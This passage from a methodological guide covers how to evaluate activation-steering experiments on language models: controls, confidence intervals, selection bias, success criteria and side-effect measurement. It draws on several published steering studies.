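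At equal KL divergence, random directions raised Qwen3-14B's logit difference by an average of 1.12, or 26.5% of the real vector's effect. Someone who compared the vector only with the unsteered model would have attributed all of this to the vector. Directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the real vector produced 73% of its effect. The vector was clearly better than random, but many quite different directions would have worked nearly as well.

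A stricter control scrambles the labels by randomly reversing the sign of each activation difference before averaging. This can be too strict because a scrambled vector may still be similar to the real one. If all the differences were identical, scrambling and rescaling them would always return the original direction or its opposite. In Luo and colleagues' data, a quarter of the scrambled vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 to the real one. Four of 320 had a larger effect than the real vector, all with cosine similarities above 0.8 to it. Failing to beat this control is therefore weak evidence against a vector, and Luo and colleagues recommend reporting the cosine similarities alongside the result.

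Researchers can also vary the prompt to find out what a vector does. Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. They tested two models with two scoring methods each. In all four cases, the vector improved the score when the user was wrong, so a test with only those prompts would have shown four successes. But the vector preserved the score when the user was right in only one case. In the other three, it may simply have made the model disagree with the user.

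The strength sweep can also find the smallest push that changes the answer for each input, as Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026) do in *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*. They steer along the J-lens vector of the token that most often ranks first in the last ten layers, just before the model answers. They try both signs and raise the strength from 0.01 up to 0.50 times the length of the activation vector, stopping when the meaning of the answer changes.

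Changing Llama-3.1-8B's answers on TriviaQA took an average intervention strength of 0.15 when the answer was correct and 0.05 when it was wrong. Fragility, or how easily an intervention changes an answer, is only a modest sign of error. Across three models and five sets of questions, a randomly chosen wrong answer was more fragile than a randomly chosen correct one about 56% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

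Their measure counts any change of answer. To adapt it to test control, a researcher could record, for each input, the smallest strength that produces the intended answer while keeping the text coherent, and count the inputs for which no strength does. This would show whether the inputs that failed at the chosen strength would have succeeded at a slightly different one.

### An interval for 76 successes in 192 swaps

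The experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that applied the same swap to several questions succeeded in 76 of 192 trials. If the trials were independent, a suitable 95% interval would be the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}} .$$

Here $\hat p = 76/192 = 0.396$, $n = 192$ and $z = 1.96$. The interval contains every true rate $p$ that lies within $z$ standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated at $p$ itself. The numbers give

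$$\frac{0.406 \pm 0.070}{1.020},$$

or about 33% to 47%.

The simpler formula $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$ gives nearly the same answer here but fails when all or nearly all trials have the same outcome. For 0 successes in 48 trials, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 7%.

But the 192 trials weren't independent. They fell into four categories of 48, with 42 successes for countries, none for number words, and 34 for months and animals combined. Once we know that swaps nearly always work for countries, we learn little from another country swap about whether swaps would work for colors or professions. For a claim about concepts in general, the effective sample size is closer to four than to 192.

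If we treat the four category rates as four measurements, they average 39.6%, with a standard deviation of at least 36 percentage points (the minimum occurs if months and animals had equal rates). Using that minimum, the standard error of the average is 18 points. With only four measurements, a 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors each way, so it runs from 0% to 97% after excluding negative values. The rate for a new category could be almost anything. For estimating a general rate, the 192 trials provide no more information than about seven independent trials.

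Resampling does something similar without a formula for the standard error. In resampling by category, each sample consists of four categories drawn at random with replacement, with all 48 trials kept from each draw. The range covers the middle 95% of the overall success rates from many such samples. About 32% of these samples contain no countries. If months and animals had 17 successes each, the range is 9% to 74%. The real split was less even, which gives a similar or wider range.

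This range is still too narrow, because resampling four categories can't show how different a fifth might be. The method works much better with dozens of groups. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* applied it to many combinations of setting and behavior, and noted that the resulting intervals cover only the models it tested.

Resampling by template treats the 16 question templates as the independent units. An interval from the 16 template rates would span at least 22% to 57%. That interval is still too narrow for a claim about new categories, because each category supplied four of the templates. If the claim covers only new questions about countries, months, animals and number words, the researcher should resample templates within each category.

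The Wilson interval for countries alone is 75% to 94%, but this is too narrow because the 48 trials reuse the same four countries. A better design would divide 192 trials among 48 categories. If the categories varied as much as they do here, the interval for the average would extend only about 12 points each way.

### The best of many candidates

Suppose a researcher tests many useless vectors, each of which moves the logit difference the right way on half of all questions. A vector's score is the share of tested questions on which it does so. On a sample of 50 questions, this score has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, so some vectors will look good by luck. The table shows the expected score of the best vector, assuming the vectors' errors are independent.

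| Vectors tried | Best score on 50 selection questions | Best score on 500 selection questions | Same vector on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 12 | 61% | 54% | 50% |
| 378 | 71% | 57% | 50% |

The last row uses the number of layer pairs in the *Power Steering* search on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Real candidates often resemble one another, which makes the bias smaller. But a single vector can supply many candidates, since five layers, two signs and four strengths give 40.

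A small selection set can also lead to the wrong choice. If one of the 378 vectors has a true success rate of 60%, it will succeed on an average of 30 of the 50 questions. The best of the useless vectors will succeed on about 35 by chance, so it will usually be selected instead. One solution is to retest the ten best candidates on a larger set of questions and then run the final test on the best of those.

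Researchers can also make fewer choices based on the behavior score. Luo and colleagues set the strength of every vector, including the controls, using only its KL divergence on unrelated prompts, so the choice of strength couldn't favor the real vector. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* chose each method's strength on the same English prompts it used for scoring, and acknowledges that this may make the scores optimistic. It kept the same strength for prompts in other languages, so those results are less affected.

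### What counts as success

Suppose an intervention raises the intended answer's logit by 2 relative to all others on five questions, where that logit starts 1, 1.5, 3, 4 and 6 below the highest one. The intervention succeeds on all five questions if success means raising the logit, but on only two if the intended answer must rank first. Requiring the answer to rank in the top five would usually give a number in between.

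This affects published results too. In the failed swaps among the 192, the model usually still gave the original answer, but the intended answer often appeared further down its ranking. Counting a swap as successful whenever the intended answer was in the top five would have raised the success rate above 40%. Similarly, Luo and colleagues found that the logit difference shifted on new data but accuracy did not improve.

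The top-one criterion is the natural test of a claim that an intervention changes answers. When an intervention fails this test, logit shifts can help explain why, because they show whether its effect was too weak or in the wrong direction.

Even a change in a model's top answer can be a misleading measure of its behavior in free text. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* tested published contrastive vectors for three behaviors in two Llama-2 models, using both multiple-choice questions and open prompts. The refusal vector strongly increased the score of the refusing option but did not detectably increase refusals in written answers. The sycophancy vector slightly lowered the multiple-choice score for sycophancy but clearly increased sycophancy in written answers. Only the hallucination vector worked by both measures.

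Scoring free text requires a judge, and the judge needs testing on each new task because agreement with people on one task doesn't guarantee agreement on another. In that experiment, the median score of three language models correlated at 0.93 with human scores on 180 responses. Luo and colleagues required an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of 0.80 against human ratings, but their automatic judge averaged only 0.56, so they based their main conclusions about written answers on human ratings.

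In multiple-choice tests, a vector may also push the model toward an answer letter instead of the answer's meaning. If the intended option is "A" on 70% of the test questions, a vector that makes the model always choose "A" scores 70%. With two options, placing the intended one equally often under each letter reduces that score to 50%.

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* tested whether steering vectors shift the score toward an answer's meaning or toward its letter. It computed contrastive vectors from questions in which A meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected", then reassigned the letters while keeping the vector, layer and strength fixed. With the original letters, the vectors shifted the score toward the intended meaning by 4.63 relative to random controls. Over the five other assignments, that shift averaged only 0.29, while the shift toward the original letters was still 3.39.

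Gradient directions are especially prone to this problem. The study also averaged gradients of the logit differences between answer letters, and the resulting direction followed the letters about twice as strongly as the contrastive vector did. The results imply that this direction pushed slightly away from the intended meaning, on average, after the letters were reassigned. This is unsurprising, because the gradients were computed from the letters' logits. A researcher who wants a direction for the meaning should average gradients over several letter assignments and test the direction on assignments not used to find it.

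On another set of questions about social behavior, however, the contrastive vectors followed the meaning more than the letters. The result of reassigning the letters is therefore hard to predict, which makes reassigning them a useful test.

### Side effects and the comparison with prompting

The widest published check of side effects on safety comes from Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark that they called SteeringControl in an earlier version from 2025. They steered three open models to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less bias, then tested each steered model on 18 datasets. Their measure of success is the share of the gap to a perfect score that steering closes, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts as 0.5. For side effects, which they call entanglement, they use

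$$E = \sqrt{\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(y_k^{\text{steered}} - y_k^{\text{unsteered}}\big)^2},$$

where $y_k$ is the score on the $k$-th dataset outside the steered behavior.

All five steering methods had substantial side effects. Steering worsened social behaviors, such as sycophancy and claiming human traits, by up to 76%. Suppressing refusal often damaged judgments about everyday morality, by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination also shifted how often models agreed with political statements, by anywhere from 25% to the right to 28% to the left, depending on the model.

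These effects appeared even though Siu and colleagues' standard setup discarded settings with a KL divergence above 0.1 on ordinary instructions. A small average change on ordinary prompts therefore does not show that a vector has no important side effects. In the 2025 version, steering changed truthfulness and reasoning scores relatively little. Earlier work on suppressing refusal had mostly checked those scores, so it would have missed the larger effects on social behavior.

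A single number for side effects also loses information. $E$ is 0.2 whether one of four scores falls by 0.4 and the others stay the same or all four rise by 0.2. Siu and colleagues therefore also report the changes for each dataset.

Testing many possible side effects produces false alarms. Even a vector that affected only its target would appear to change about three of 66 other behaviors if each were tested at the 5% level. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measures how steering for one behavior affects others, using about 128,000 generated texts per model and scoring each on 67 behaviors. For each pair of steered and measured behaviors, it fits a slope for every prompt and divides the average slope by its standard error. To filter out noise, it sets the effect to zero if this ratio is too small.

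Some side effects appear only under adversarial prompts. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) tested methods that stop models from refusing harmless requests. The methods preserved the models' general abilities and their refusal of plainly harmful requests, but made the models much more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. The test population for a safety intervention therefore has to include adversarial prompts.

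*Does Steering Break Your Model?* compared the success and side effects of steering and prompting in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Any method that changed activations and expressed the target concept more strongly than prompting also had larger side effects overall. The table shows some of the results for Gemma-2-2B, scored from 0 to 2. In each cell, the first number is for English prompts and the second is the average for Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts.

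| Method | Gain in expressing the concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96, 1.03 | 0.11, 0.20 | 0.01, 0.02 |
| A-PSR (learned, with variable strength) | 1.31, 1.34 | 0.48, 0.58 | 0.07, 0.05 |
| SSV (learned vector) | 0.71, 0.68 | 0.54, 0.77 | 0.35, 0.52 |
| Difference of means | 0.31, 0.31 | 0.27, 0.61 | 0.26, 0.58 |

When the difference of means was applied to other languages, the damage to relevance and fluency more than doubled, even though the first column alone shows perfect transfer. A-PSR expressed the concept more strongly than prompting, but its answers were much less relevant, so the choice between them depends on how much relevance matters.

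### Stating the result

A good statement of a result can fit in one paragraph. Here is an invented example for a "yes" direction:

> The direction is the mean gradient of the yes–no logit difference over 200 English questions. We used 100 other questions to choose layer 14 and a strength of 0.4 times the median activation length. We then tested the direction on 400 questions from 40 new topics, all of which the unsteered model answers "no". Steering changed the answer to "yes" on 58% (95% interval 47–69%, resampling topics), left it at "no" on 35%, and made it unclear on 7%. The logit difference moved toward "no" on 12%. Random vectors of the same length changed 3% of answers to "yes", and a prompt asking for "yes" changed 96%. Steering lowered accuracy on an unrelated knowledge test from 71% to 66%.

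A more common kind of statement about the same experiment would be:

> We find a direction that controls whether the model says "yes". It raises the yes–no logit difference by 2.9 on average and changes up to 74% of answers.

Both statements could be true if 74% is the best score on the 100 questions used to choose the settings. The words "up to" are the only sign of that selection, and the average logit shift doesn't show that 12% of questions moved the wrong way. The shorter version also leaves out the kind of questions tested and the loss of accuracy elsewhere. A reader couldn't tell from it that the direction fails on about two in five new questions, or that asking the model for "yes" works far better.
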